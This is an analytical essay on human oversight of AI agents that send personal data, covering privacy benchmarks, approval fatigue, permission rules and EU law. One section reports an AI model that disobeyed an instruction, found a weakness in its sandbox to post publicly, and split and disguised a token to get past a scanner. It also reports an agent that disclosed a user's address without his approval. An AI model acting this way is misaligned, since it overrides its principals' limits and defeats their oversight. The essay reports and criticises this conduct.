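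The 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, which had more than 100 contributors from AI companies, government institutes, universities and civil society, takes a similar view. Principle 10 of its companion report on agents holds that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It calls for human decisions at defined points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. It lists four methods: approval at those points, monitoring while the agent runs, review of its actions in batches, and oversight with the help of other AI systems. It also says developers should use the agent's actual performance to decide when to relax the approval requirements.

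For the dental claim, this could mean the agent searches the insurer's website freely, asks before submitting the form, and gives the user a weekly list of its smaller transfers. After enough claims without a mistake, it might submit the form without asking.

It could take many supervised transfers to show that an agent is reliable. If it makes n similar, independent transfers without a mistake, we can say with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 3/n. After 300 clean transfers, the rate is probably under 1%, but one person's dental claims would take many years to produce that many. Somebody also has to check all 300, because a mistake that nobody notices is counted as a success. When the maker replaces the model, much of the record may no longer apply.

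### What contextual integrity asks of the agent

Supporters of this view need to define good judgement about a transfer, and most of the research uses contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. The theory holds that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient can appropriately share with a physician but would not expect to reach a bank's loan officer, although the data is equally sensitive in both cases.

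The theory describes each flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the set of conditions under which the information may be shared, such as "in confidence" or "only to assess this claim". Here are the parameters for two transfers in the dental claim.

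| Parameter | Invoice to the insurer | Letter to the translation service |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The agent, on the user's behalf | The agent, on the user's behalf |
| Recipient | The company that handles the claim | A company the agent found online |
| Subject | The user | The user, and anyone else the letter mentions |
| Information type | Treatment and price | Diagnosis, treatment and medicines |
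| Transmission principle | The insurer uses it to assess the claim | The service translates it and keeps no copy, if its terms say so |

The first transfer is easy to judge because patients have sent invoices to insurers for decades, and everyone involved knows what the invoice is for. Judging the second depends almost entirely on the last row. A professional translator with a duty of confidentiality is probably a proper recipient, but a free website that keeps every text to train its own software probably isn't. The agent would have to read the service's terms to tell them apart, and few people have settled expectations about software passing their medical letters to other software. The agent can use contextual integrity to work out which facts to look for, but a new setting may not yet have a norm to apply.

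Whether the agent should send data can also depend on the purpose. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) gives the example of a postal address, which belongs in a delivery order but not in a request for product support. Under its definition, a disclosure has to be both appropriate for the recipient and necessary for the task, so even a suitable translator should get only the pages that need translating.

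### How well agents judge

Early tests asked language models about written scenarios. ConfAIde (2024) used short descriptions of situations, and PrivacyLens (2024) added a single action at the end. As *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) points out, PrivacyLens showed that a model's answers about privacy may not predict its actions. Newer benchmarks therefore give agents working tools and examine what the agents send. *ToolPrivacyBench* checks whether data needed for one step of a task also reaches tools that don't need it, as would happen if the agent included the user's policy number in the translation request.

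The most recent large test is *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which has 936 tasks set in simulated versions of applications such as Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp, filled with invented data. In one task, a recruiting coordinator asks the agent to email a manager about each job candidate's status. The documents the agent needs contain a note that one candidate has disclosed a misdemeanour from 2017. The manager is allowed to know the candidates' status and qualifications but not the results of background checks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra included the note in the email.

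Guo and colleagues count a task as leaking if at least one protected item reaches someone outside the permitted group. They ran each task five times with 12 combinations of a model and a harness. The table shows seven of these combinations.

| Model and harness | Tasks completed | Tasks that leaked in the first run | Tasks that leaked in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
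| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These figures don't estimate how often agents leak in normal use. The researchers reworded the instructions to encourage oversharing without requesting it, for instance by asking for the source's exact wording, and then kept only the tasks on which an agent with GPT-5.6 Sol had leaked. The comparisons between agents are more informative than the absolute rates. Leakage varied greatly between agents that completed nearly all the tasks, so a user can't assume that an agent that does its tasks well will also judge transfers well. The same model also leaked more in one harness than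 in another. Agents often leaked on a task they had previously handled without leaking, so a short record without leaks is weak evidence of reliability.

The agents were better at protecting obviously sensitive information. On average they leaked 17.1% of the credit card details and 29.4% of the US social security numbers that they should have protected, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. Some of this may reflect disagreement about norms. A person who checked a sample of 157 protected items agreed with 94.3% of the classifications, but thought, for example, that hotel staff could reasonably know some of a guest's preferences. Such disagreement does not excuse the agents' failure with the background check.

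Staab and colleagues at Google Research measured how these errors build up over time. Their benchmark, PrivacyBench, has 986 sequences of four to eight tasks, or 5,873 tasks in all. The agent works with a user's mail, calendar and notes, and new messages arrive between tasks. Each sensitive fact has a hidden list of the people who may know it, and the agent can complete every task without telling anyone else. Six models avoided leaks in 68.1% to 89.5% of individual tasks, but in only 13.0% to 52.9% of whole sequences.

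The gap is about what arithmetic predicts. An average sequence has six tasks. If leaks were independent, an agent that is safe on 89.5% of tasks would complete 0.895⁶, or 51%, of sequences without a leak, and one that is safe on 68.1% would complete 10%. An error rate that sounds tolerable for one errand therefore makes a leak likely within a week of errands.

A basic instruction to protect privacy made little difference, changing the agents' share of safe tasks by at most 3.2 percentage points and sometimes lowering it. Roh and colleagues had found much the same with shopping agents.

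Staab and colleagues got better results by making the agent plan. Before the model acts, their system, PrivacyFlow, has it list each intended disclosure, along with the information's source, the purpose, and what the recipient could infer, since an agent can leave out a secret and still send enough for the recipient to guess it. The system then shortens the message, blocks it or asks the user. PrivacyFlow raised the share of completed sequences without a detected leak by 22 to 55 percentage points across the six models, which suggests that current models can reason about privacy considerably better than they normally act. The same team built both the benchmark and the defence, and language models judged the results, so an independent test would be useful. The team also found that letting the system ask the user when uncertain could increase the number of authorised tasks it completed, but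 this returns some of the work to the user.

An agent that tries hard to be helpful may also disclose more. *CI-Work* (2026) tested agents on office tasks and found violation rates from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3. Agents that passed on more of what the recipient needed also tended to leak more of the rest (correlation 0.40). DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3 are old now, but the tension seems likely to persist, because an assistant also fails if it leaves out something important.

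### Two cases from 2026

Late in September 2026, Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Meta's new agent Muse sell his computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, according to an Associated Press story on the news site KSL, Muse had accepted a stranger's offer and given out Robb's home address, and the buyer was outside his house late at night. Muse told the buyer "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb was not there and knew nothing about the sale.

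Meta told Robb that the disclosure resulted from permissions he had granted earlier. He had chosen "always allow" when he gave Muse access to his Marketplace profile, and had put his pickup address in a template for its replies to buyers. He had still expected the agent to check with him before accepting an offer or sharing the address. With another item, Muse seemed to tell a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged the pricing error.

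Most of the parameters of this transfer look normal, since sellers do give their address to buyers who are coming to collect something. The problem was the transmission principle, because people usually share an address for pickup after agreeing to a sale and a time. An agent with good judgement would have noticed that Robb had agreed to neither. The case is also difficult for supporters of standing rules, because Muse apparently acted within a permission Robb had given. Formally, the transfer resulted from his decision, but he did not know he had made it.

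In the other case, an agent disobeyed an explicit limit. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that the company built to work alone for very long periods and was using internally. OpenAI asked it to improve the training of a small language model for a public contest and told it to post its results only to Slack. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit results on GitHub. Where earlier models had given up, it spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one, and posted its method publicly.

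OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six successive record entries cited it. The information was only a training technique, but closing the submission would have been just as ineffective for a customer's file.

In another task, a scanner blocked the same model because its message contained an authentication token, a code that works like a password. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and put them back together later. Each step might have looked acceptable to someone approving actions one at a time.

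OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from these incidents, and trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions instead of one action at a time. If the monitor finds signs that the model is getting around a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations and reported that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only low-severity cases, but it gave no detection rate. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored limited access, though in September, as noted earlier, another of its agents got past a network filter during training.

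In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for pausing and for publishing the details, but he does not accept monitoring as a medium- or long-term answer if the models keep trying to escape their limits and get better at it. His objection seems right for a model that works against its restrictions, since the monitor has to catch every attempt. It applies less to Muse, which had no need to evade anything.

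### Training an agent to ask

An agent would need less monitoring if it knew when to consult a person. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a two-player game. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and at the same time the person chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The person can change or stop the agent's proposed action only if the agent asks and the person is overseeing. Otherwise, the action goes ahead.

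In the main version, both players receive the same reward:

R = −λ·(unsafe action) − c₁·(agent asks) − c₂·(person oversees)

Each bracket is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. λ is the penalty for an unsafe action, and c₁ and c₂ are the penalties for asking and overseeing. For a single decision where acting alone would be unsafe with probability p and oversight would prevent the harm, asking is worthwhile if pλ > c₁ + c₂. In one of the experiments, λ was 50 and c₁ and c₂ were each 0.1, so the agent should ask about such a decision whenever the risk exceeds 0.4%. For a user who thinks exposing a bank statement is a thousand times worse than answering a question, the threshold would be 0.1%.

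Overman and Bayati also prove a more general result. It assumes that any gain a player makes by changing its own behaviour equals the change in a quantity Φ that both players share, and that the person gets no separate benefit from being asked. Under these assumptions, if the agent does better by acting than by asking, Φ has not fallen, so the person is no worse off. The result is true by definition when the agent and the person have identical rewards. The first assumption is hard to meet, because an agent's maker may gain from finished tasks in a way that the user does not.

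For their main experiment, the researchers turned 144 scenarios about tools such as email and payment services into simple decision problems. They trained one language model as the agent and another as the human overseer. In scenarios kept out of training, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky points and 3.9% of the safe ones. The overseer stepped in at 99.8% of the risky points and 2.7% of the safe ones.

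This is an encouraging result about learning when to ask, but the test conditions were unlike those of a person with a dental claim. No people took part, and a real user might be asleep, in a hurry or wrong. The scenarios also came with labels for which points were risky, and the agent learned from rewards based on them. Nobody supplies those labels for real transfers, and the tests by Guo and colleagues suggest that agents often fail to recognise that they are disclosing something they shouldn't, in which case they cannot ask about it. Overman and Bayati gave the person no way to override an agent that chooses to act, because they wanted to study what makes an agent defer. A product with the same design would let the agent decide when its user is in command.

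### When supervision comes after the transfer

A weekly review comes too late to overrule a transfer, as the contest entry and Robb's address both show. Supervision after the fact therefore does not give the user command over transfers they would have refused. A monitor that pauses the session before the data leaves works more like an approval prompt that appears only when something looks wrong. Its value depends on whether it reacts in time and how much it misses.

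Defenders of this view can reply that most transfers don't need to be reversible. If the agent looks up the insurer's opening hours or downloads a blank claim form, the worst outcome is trivial, and interrupting the user every time would be worse than the occasional mistake. The user can review such transfers later and correct any recurring mistakes. Principle 10 allows this because it ties human decisions to risk and reversibility, so it doesn't require batch review for medical letters.

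The reply is good as long as someone other than the agent decides which transfers are low-risk. If the agent decides, its blind spots affect how it classifies transfers as well as what it sends. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, agents leaked the most information in categories that look harmless, such as bookings and preferences. Robb's address probably also looked harmless in a template meant for buyers.

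One way to keep the benefit is to let the agent's judgement restrict transfers but not extend them. The user, or software applying the user's rules, would decide which kinds of data the agent may send to which recipients without asking. Within those limits, the agent could still hold back the paragraph about anxiety medication, or ask about a permitted transfer that seems odd. It could not decide by itself to trust a new translation company with the letter. If its judgement were poor, the user would be no worse protected than with the rules alone. The agent would still have to ask about every recipient the rules didn't cover, and those questions would help only if the user answered them with some care.

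## Whether people decide well when an agent asks them

Approval prompts protect private data only if people answer them carefully. Limits and rules set in advance require the same care, and one careless choice in setting them can affect many transfers. If people handle prompts, limits and rules badly, the case for letting the agent decide is stronger, even though agents also make many disclosure errors.

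Much of the evidence comes from programmers, who approve commands more often than transfers of personal data, so it applies only roughly to someone deciding whether an agent may send their data for a dental claim.

### What people agreed to share

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 adults in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Participants chose which tools and data the assistant would need for five requests. They then answered 20 questions about whether it could share particular data with particular tools, such as a calendar, a bank or a hospital booking service. For each item they could choose "always share", "share, but ask me next time", "don't share, but ask me next time" or "never share". In five of the questions, the researchers added data that the task did not need. Every question included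 a warning that the assistant or its tools might ask for too much. Help Net Security covered the study in December 2025 in *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission*.

Oversharing was more common than withholding needed information. About 97% of participants at least once shared something the task didn't need, and nine in ten did so on at least 15.4% of the requests they saw. About 91% at least once withheld something the task needed. Nobody got every request right, and only 18.7% were right on 90% or more.

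People were most careful with data that looks sensitive. They withheld their social security number in 46.3% of cases and passport information in 54.0%, although tasks often needed them. But when the assistant asked for the name of an online workspace, they shared it needlessly 88.9% of the time. Some of these errors hardly matter. A person who withholds a social security number may also prefer to give up the task.

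The answers also varied by area of life. The table shows the average share of requests that got each permanent answer.

| Area | Always share | Never share |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 55.6% | 2.9% |
| Health and fitness | 48.9% | 7.7% |
| Smart home | 41.6% | 9.3% |
| Travel | 36.0% | 10.5% |
| Shopping | 32.2% | 12.0% |
| Work | 30.8% | 8.6% |
| Social life | 30.4% | 8.1% |
| Finance | 22.2% | 16.9% |
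| All areas | 33.8% | 10.7% |

The figure for health is surprisingly high, though some of these requests came from fitness and diet apps. Even participants who had named health as a privacy concern chose "always share" for 44.6% of health requests. Someone with a dental claim might therefore be careful with the bank statement but give the agent permanent permission to share the dentist's letter.

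People were more cautious when asked for unneeded data. On questions that contained only needed data, 68.0% of participants chose "never share" at least once, compared with 78.8% on questions that also contained unneeded data. The proportion who chose "always share" at least once fell from 82.8% to 74.4%. Part of that fall may have occurred because only five questions contained unneeded data, which gave participants fewer chances to choose "always share". The rise in "never share" is more convincing because it happened despite there being fewer questions.

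This caution depended on people noticing that the data was unneeded. They shared it about 78% of the time when they believed the task needed it, and still shared it 38% of the time when they recognised that the task did not.

People may act differently with their own data than they did in these simulated requests. Participants weren't sharing their real passports, which probably made them more willing to share. But they also had no errand of their own to finish, and the researchers had asked about their privacy concerns beforehand to make them think more carefully, which may have made them less willing. It is hard to tell which effect is larger.

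### Whether software can predict the answers

Wu, Yang and colleagues also built a model to answer on the user's behalf. It combines OpenAI's o3-mini, a language model that is given the user's earlier decisions, with a method that finds users who made similar choices. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. When it answered only where its confidence was high, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it covered just 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user.

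The 85.1% is less impressive than it sounds because about 69% of the decisions in the data were to share, so a program that always shared would have been right that often. The model was right 66.9% of the time without any history of the user's decisions, and 77.7% with a history of one to four earlier tasks. The researchers used only the "always" and "never" answers, which leaves out requests that people wanted to see again, and those are probably harder to predict. The model granted 15.2% of the requests that users had refused.

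The model could spare people many questions by predicting their answers, but it would not improve their decisions. It learns what people chose, whether or not the task needed the data, so it would repeat their oversharing. An attacker might also manipulate it. Brian Sathianathan of Iterate.ai told Help Net Security that instructions planted in a document could shift what such a system treats as necessary data.

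### How often people approve in practice

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve nearly all of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93%, and its later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Both figures are self-reported, and they do not by themselves show that users were careless. If 3% of an agent's requests were improper, a perfect reviewer would still approve the other 97%.

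Anthropic also ran a more informative experiment, with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This result is also self-reported, and Anthropic published it to explain why it was replacing prompts with an automated check. Mistakes in the test environment could not harm the testers' own files, so people at home might catch more. The decline over a session fits approval fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked fastest.

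In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The most common type was access to the internet, outside services and connected tools (36%), which is the category closest to an outbound transfer. The least common was reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%).

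Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were only slightly less likely than the others to often approve some type of action without a close look (61% against 67%), and the difference could be chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who did not (70% against 43%). This gap remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long each developer had used agents, which matters because people who use agents more may both hear about more problems and approve more. The answers are self-reports, and developers may not remember their approvals accurately.

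Reviewers of finished code also seem to become less demanding. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers seven months in which 400 repeat reviewers made 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments per review fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient about all code.

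Agents may have started writing better code, in which case approving more of it was reasonable. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, so they could not rule this out. They found that the median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This includes time in the queue, so it does not show whether reviewers took more care or spent longer reading.

Experience may change how people supervise agents as well as how much. Digital Watch Observatory's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a company analysis which found that experienced users let the agent work without approval more often but also interrupted it more often. This style of supervision may suit programming, where people can often undo a bad edit, better than it suits data transfers.

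### Rules that people write to avoid prompts

Coding agents also provide some evidence that people who set standing rules in advance often make them too broad. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. It reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules it considers almost as broad, such as permission to run any Python program. A Python program can read a folder and upload it, so such a rule permits nearly every transfer.

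These figures are also self-reported, and they describe people who wanted to get on with their programming. Anthropic notes that many users set up blanket rules for convenience. Someone deciding which companies may have their medical records might write much narrower rules. But a user who writes a rule to stop the prompts has the same motive as one who clicks "yes" without reading, and the rule also applies to later requests.

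The sharing study supports the same conclusion. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed some data, they chose "always share" 30.2% of the time, granting standing permission because of a misunderstanding.

### Why users may be poor overseers of their own agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that using an agent weakens the abilities people need to oversee it. Users have to complete a task with the agent while checking whether each step is accurate and safe. The material to check is long, arrives quickly and comes from several parts of the system. People under this load fall back on quick judgements, such as accepting a suggestion because a machine made it, and do not easily switch to slower thinking mid-task.

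The longer-term part of the argument builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which argues that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less the operator knows about the state of the work when something goes wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers may treat approvals as a sign of success when they train an agent. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which users will check even less carefully.

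Mitchell and colleagues are not persuaded by the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine gives the user a page to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already running. They agree with others that better displays and logs would help, but don't expect these to solve the problem, because users rarely study explanations in detail and a wrong explanation can mislead them. They also doubt that training agents to follow human preferences will make oversight unnecessary, because the preferences would come from the same tired users.

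This position paper does not test its argument on people who approve transfers. Some of its evidence is only loosely related, such as an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The loss of professional skill also matters less for approving transfers, since a patient needs no practice to know that a dentist's letter is private. Losing track of the work seems more serious. After twenty approvals, the user may not remember which documents the agent has opened, which makes even an accurate prompt hard to judge.

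### How many improper transfers get through

Suppose an agent asks N questions, the user should refuse a share p of them, and the user catches an improper request with probability d. The expected number of improper transfers that get through is

N × p × (1 − d).

Anthropic's experiment suggests that d falls as N rises, so asking about more transfers may not always catch more of the improper ones. This makes it worth comparing different ways of dividing the work between questions and rules.

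A hypothetical agent makes 200 transfers in one long session, and the user should refuse six of them. If the agent asks about every transfer, the number of requests (N) is 200 and the share the user should refuse (p) is 3%.

Suppose the user has written narrow rules that cover 180 of the transfers. The rules wrongly allow two of the six improper transfers, for example by letting the bank statement go to the insurer. The agent asks about the other 20 transfers, which include the other four improper ones, so p is 20%. Broad rules wrongly allow five of the six improper transfers, and the agent asks about only five transfers, one of which is improper.

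The table uses two sets of values for d. The hopeful set assumes that users catch 60% of improper requests when they get 20 questions or fewer, and 20% when they get 200. The 60% is close to how often participants in the sharing study refused to share data they knew the task did not need. The other set, based on Anthropic's testers, uses 17% for the first 50 questions and 5% after that, an average of 8% over 200 questions.

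| Arrangement | Questions | Improper transfers, hopeful values | Improper transfers, testers' values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | 200 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Narrow rules, ask about the rest | 20 | 2 + 1.6 = 3.6 | 2 + 3.3 = 5.3 |
| Broad rules, ask about the rest | 5 | 5 + 0.4 = 5.4 | 5 + 0.8 = 5.8 |
| Narrow rules, refuse the rest | 0 | 2 | 2 |

With the hopeful values, narrow rules remove nine-tenths of the questions and prevent a quarter of the improper transfers that get through when the agent asks about everything. With the testers' values, they remove as many questions but protect hardly any more data, because users miss most improper requests either way. Broad rules do worse than asking about everything with either set of values. If the software refuses whatever the rules do not cover, the only improper transfers that get through are those the rules wrongly allow, but the software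 also blocks 16 proper transfers, which might include sending the letter to a translator.

The comparison depends on how good the rules are. With the testers' values, narrow rules beat asking about everything only if they allow at most two of the six improper transfers. If they allowed three and the agent asked about the other three, about 5.5 would get through, the same as with 200 questions.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, found a similar pattern in a simulation with 125 actions by coding agents. In one version, the simulated reviewer is perfect for the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When the software sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. That fell to 42% when the software sent only the 64% of actions it rated riskiest. This result follows from the fatigue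 built into the model. Turan proposes a study to measure how quickly real reviewers' reliability falls.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Turan's simulation and the decline among Anthropic's testers indirectly support showing people fewer prompts. A better test would randomly assign people to see few or many prompts about transfers and compare how many improper requests they catch. The calculation also suggests that fewer prompts will not be enough if people miss most improper requests from the start.

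Another remedy is grouped review, in which the agent batches related actions and the user judges them together. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it but do not test it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its individual requests. This suggests that people pay more attention to a whole plan, but they may reject a plan because they want a different design rather than because they noticed a risk. Large groups are also hard to check. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 55% of developers found large changes, or changes across many files, difficult to review.

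A short list might work well for the dental claim. If the user saw "invoice to the insurer" next to "letter to Acme Translate", the unfamiliar company would stand out, though it probably wouldn't in a list of forty transfers.

The same survey provides some support for better displays. Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what an agent has changed, were less likely to approve four types of action, including access to personal data, without close review. The survey cannot show whether inspecting diffs made them more careful or whether they were more careful to begin with. General warnings seem to be of limited use, since participants in the sharing study saw one with every question and still overshared. A prompt that shows the exact recipient and the data to be sent might work better, but that needs testing with people who have a task to finish.

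A delay before sensitive data leaves the device would give people time to think. Mitchell and colleagues propose related measures, such as asking users to record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation, or to state the assumption behind their approval. They do not test these measures on agents, and they mention early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. A delay triggered only by obviously sensitive data would miss many errors, because people already hesitate over social security numbers but overshare things that look harmless. Delaying the first transfer to any new recipient might catch more.

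An automated check that replaces the prompt has the most test results of any remedy, although the figures are self-reported. Anthropic's checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. It missed 116, of which the testers had refused only six, so also requiring their approval would have caught about 5% of what the checker missed. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the checker missed 17% of 52 real actions that overstepped an agent's instructions and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions.

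These results are much better than the testers'. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, which makes them easier for a general checker to catch. The checker would not know that the user's cousin works at the translation company, and a user who never saw a prompt could not object.

Like the Global Privacy Assembly, Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing overseers with planted errors. Those who miss one could take a break or retrain, but an employer could also use the results to monitor staff. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the person who approves an action should not benefit from it. A company can arrange this for its employees' data transfers, but someone filing their own dental claim benefits from the payment and is the only person available to refuse the transfer.

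## Whose command counts, and what the law requires

Someone who uses an agent to file their own dental claim is the agent's user, the laptop's owner and the main person the documents describe. At work, these roles usually belong to different people, whose wishes can conflict.

Suppose a shift manager asks the agent on a work laptop to redo next month's rota. The agent searches the manager's mailbox and finds a medical note saying that a colleague has epilepsy and should not work nights. It then finds an online scheduling service and proposes to upload the note with the rota. The manager has told the agent to send whatever it needs. The employer forbids staff from sending health data to outside services. Nobody has asked the colleague, who doesn't know the manager uses an agent.

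| Party | What they probably want | Their power over the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| The manager, who is the user | A finished rota | Can approve, refuse or stop it |
| The employer | No health data outside the company | Chooses the agent, its permissions and the network rules |
| The agent's provider | A product that works, and perhaps data to improve it | Writes the software, sets the defaults and may run the model |
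| The colleague, who is the data subject | As few people as possible knowing about the epilepsy | None while the agent works |

The colleague whose medical history would be shared has the most to lose but the least control over whether it is sent. An approval prompt would go to the manager, who has no right to disclose that history, however carefully they read the prompt.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission warned in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that when someone connects an agent to their email or direct messages, the people who write to them probably don't know that the agent exists or that it may process their data.

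### Who answers for the data under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, places most duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. For the rota, the controller is the employer, because the manager acts on its behalf. A company that handles data on the controller's instructions is a processor.

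The AEPD treats an agent as a means of processing data, so the controller is responsible for choosing and configuring it. A company that supplies the agent as a service is normally the controller's processor. Other recipients, such as an insurer that receives data on treatment costs from a clinic's agent, may be controllers themselves. The AEPD expects the controller to document these data flows and identify each party's role.

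The manager's "send whatever you need" is an instruction, and the employer's ban overrides it. It is not legal consent, because only the colleague can consent to the use of her data. The employer's permission would not be enough either, because the GDPR prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies. An exception for duties under employment law may let the employer keep the note and plan shifts around it. With a suitable contract, the employer might also be able to use an outside scheduling company without the colleague's consent. But the employer would still have to show that the company needed to know about the epilepsy, even though telling it "no night shifts" would be enough.

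The AEPD gives a similar example. An organisation that wants to know whether an employee is on an event's guest list could download the whole list or ask the organiser about that one person. Whether a person or an agent does the job, the amount of data involved depends on how the organisation designed the task and what instructions it gave.

This is part of data protection by design, which the GDPR requires both when a controller chooses its tools and when it uses them. According to the AEPD, an agent should collect only the data its task strictly needs, use it only for the stated purpose, and keep its operations traceable. By default, the controller should also prevent it from storing unnecessary data. Agents can sometimes protect data better than the manual process they replace, for example by using sensitive data without showing it to a human operator. Software on the laptop could read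 the medical note and pass on only the restriction on night work.

Limits and rules set in advance meet the GDPR's duty to protect data by design better than approval prompts alone. If the agent offers to send the whole note when only part of it is needed, the manager has to catch an excess that the employer should have prevented. But the GDPR does not require a particular technique, and an employer could reasonably use prompts as one of several safeguards.

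### Recipients in other countries

In the GDPR, "transfer" has a narrower meaning than in most discussions of agents. It covers sending personal data to an international organisation or to a third country, in practice one outside the European Economic Area. Unless the European Commission has decided that the country protects data adequately, the controller generally needs a safeguard such as standard contract clauses, or one of a few narrow exceptions.

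The AEPD says that any additional transfers an agent causes need these guarantees, and that the controller must inform people about them and enter them in its records. If the guarantees are missing, the controller should consider redesigning the agent or choosing another.

An agent with open web access could pick a scheduling service in a country that nobody at the company has assessed. The controller also has to tell both users and data subjects about additional recipients, which is difficult if the agent chooses them mid-task. An employer probably can't meet these duties without a list of approved destinations or a hold on every new one.

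The AEPD adds that organisations should not let agents consent automatically without some control. An agent that clicks "I accept" on the scheduling service's terms might agree to let the service reuse the rota to train its models.

### Why the rule on automated decisions often misses a transfer

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right often does not apply when an agent sends someone's data without human approval.

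The AEPD discusses sending information by email or file transfer under "other automated actions", which can endanger confidentiality without falling under Article 22. It says an effect is significant enough for Article 22 only if the decision could significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact, or in extreme cases exclude or discriminate against them.

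If the agent cut the colleague's hours because of her epilepsy, Article 22 could well apply to that decision. Uploading her note would usually not count as a decision about her, though she might mind the upload more than the cut. Her employer could also restore her hours more easily than her privacy.

The line between sending information and making an automated decision is not completely clear. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an agent might fall under Article 22 if it sent an insurer its own estimate of someone's health risk rather than an existing document.

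Even when Article 22 does not apply, the employer still needs a lawful basis for sending the note, and must limit the data and keep it secure. The colleague has these protections, but no right to insist that a human approve the upload.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, interpret its output and stop it. They must also be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system or to override its output. This is close to the 2019 definition of human-in-command, but the power goes to whoever the organisation using the system assigns to oversight, not to every user or to the people the data describes.

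Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, not on how much data it sends. An agent for filing one's own dental claims would normally not be high-risk. The rota agent is closer to qualifying, because the list of high-risk uses includes systems meant to allocate work based on personal traits. Even if it did qualify, Article 14 would not require a person to approve each transfer.

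These duties do not apply yet. The May 2026 *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Giardini, 2026) recorded a provisional deal between the European Parliament and the Council on the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act. The Omnibus entered into force in July. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

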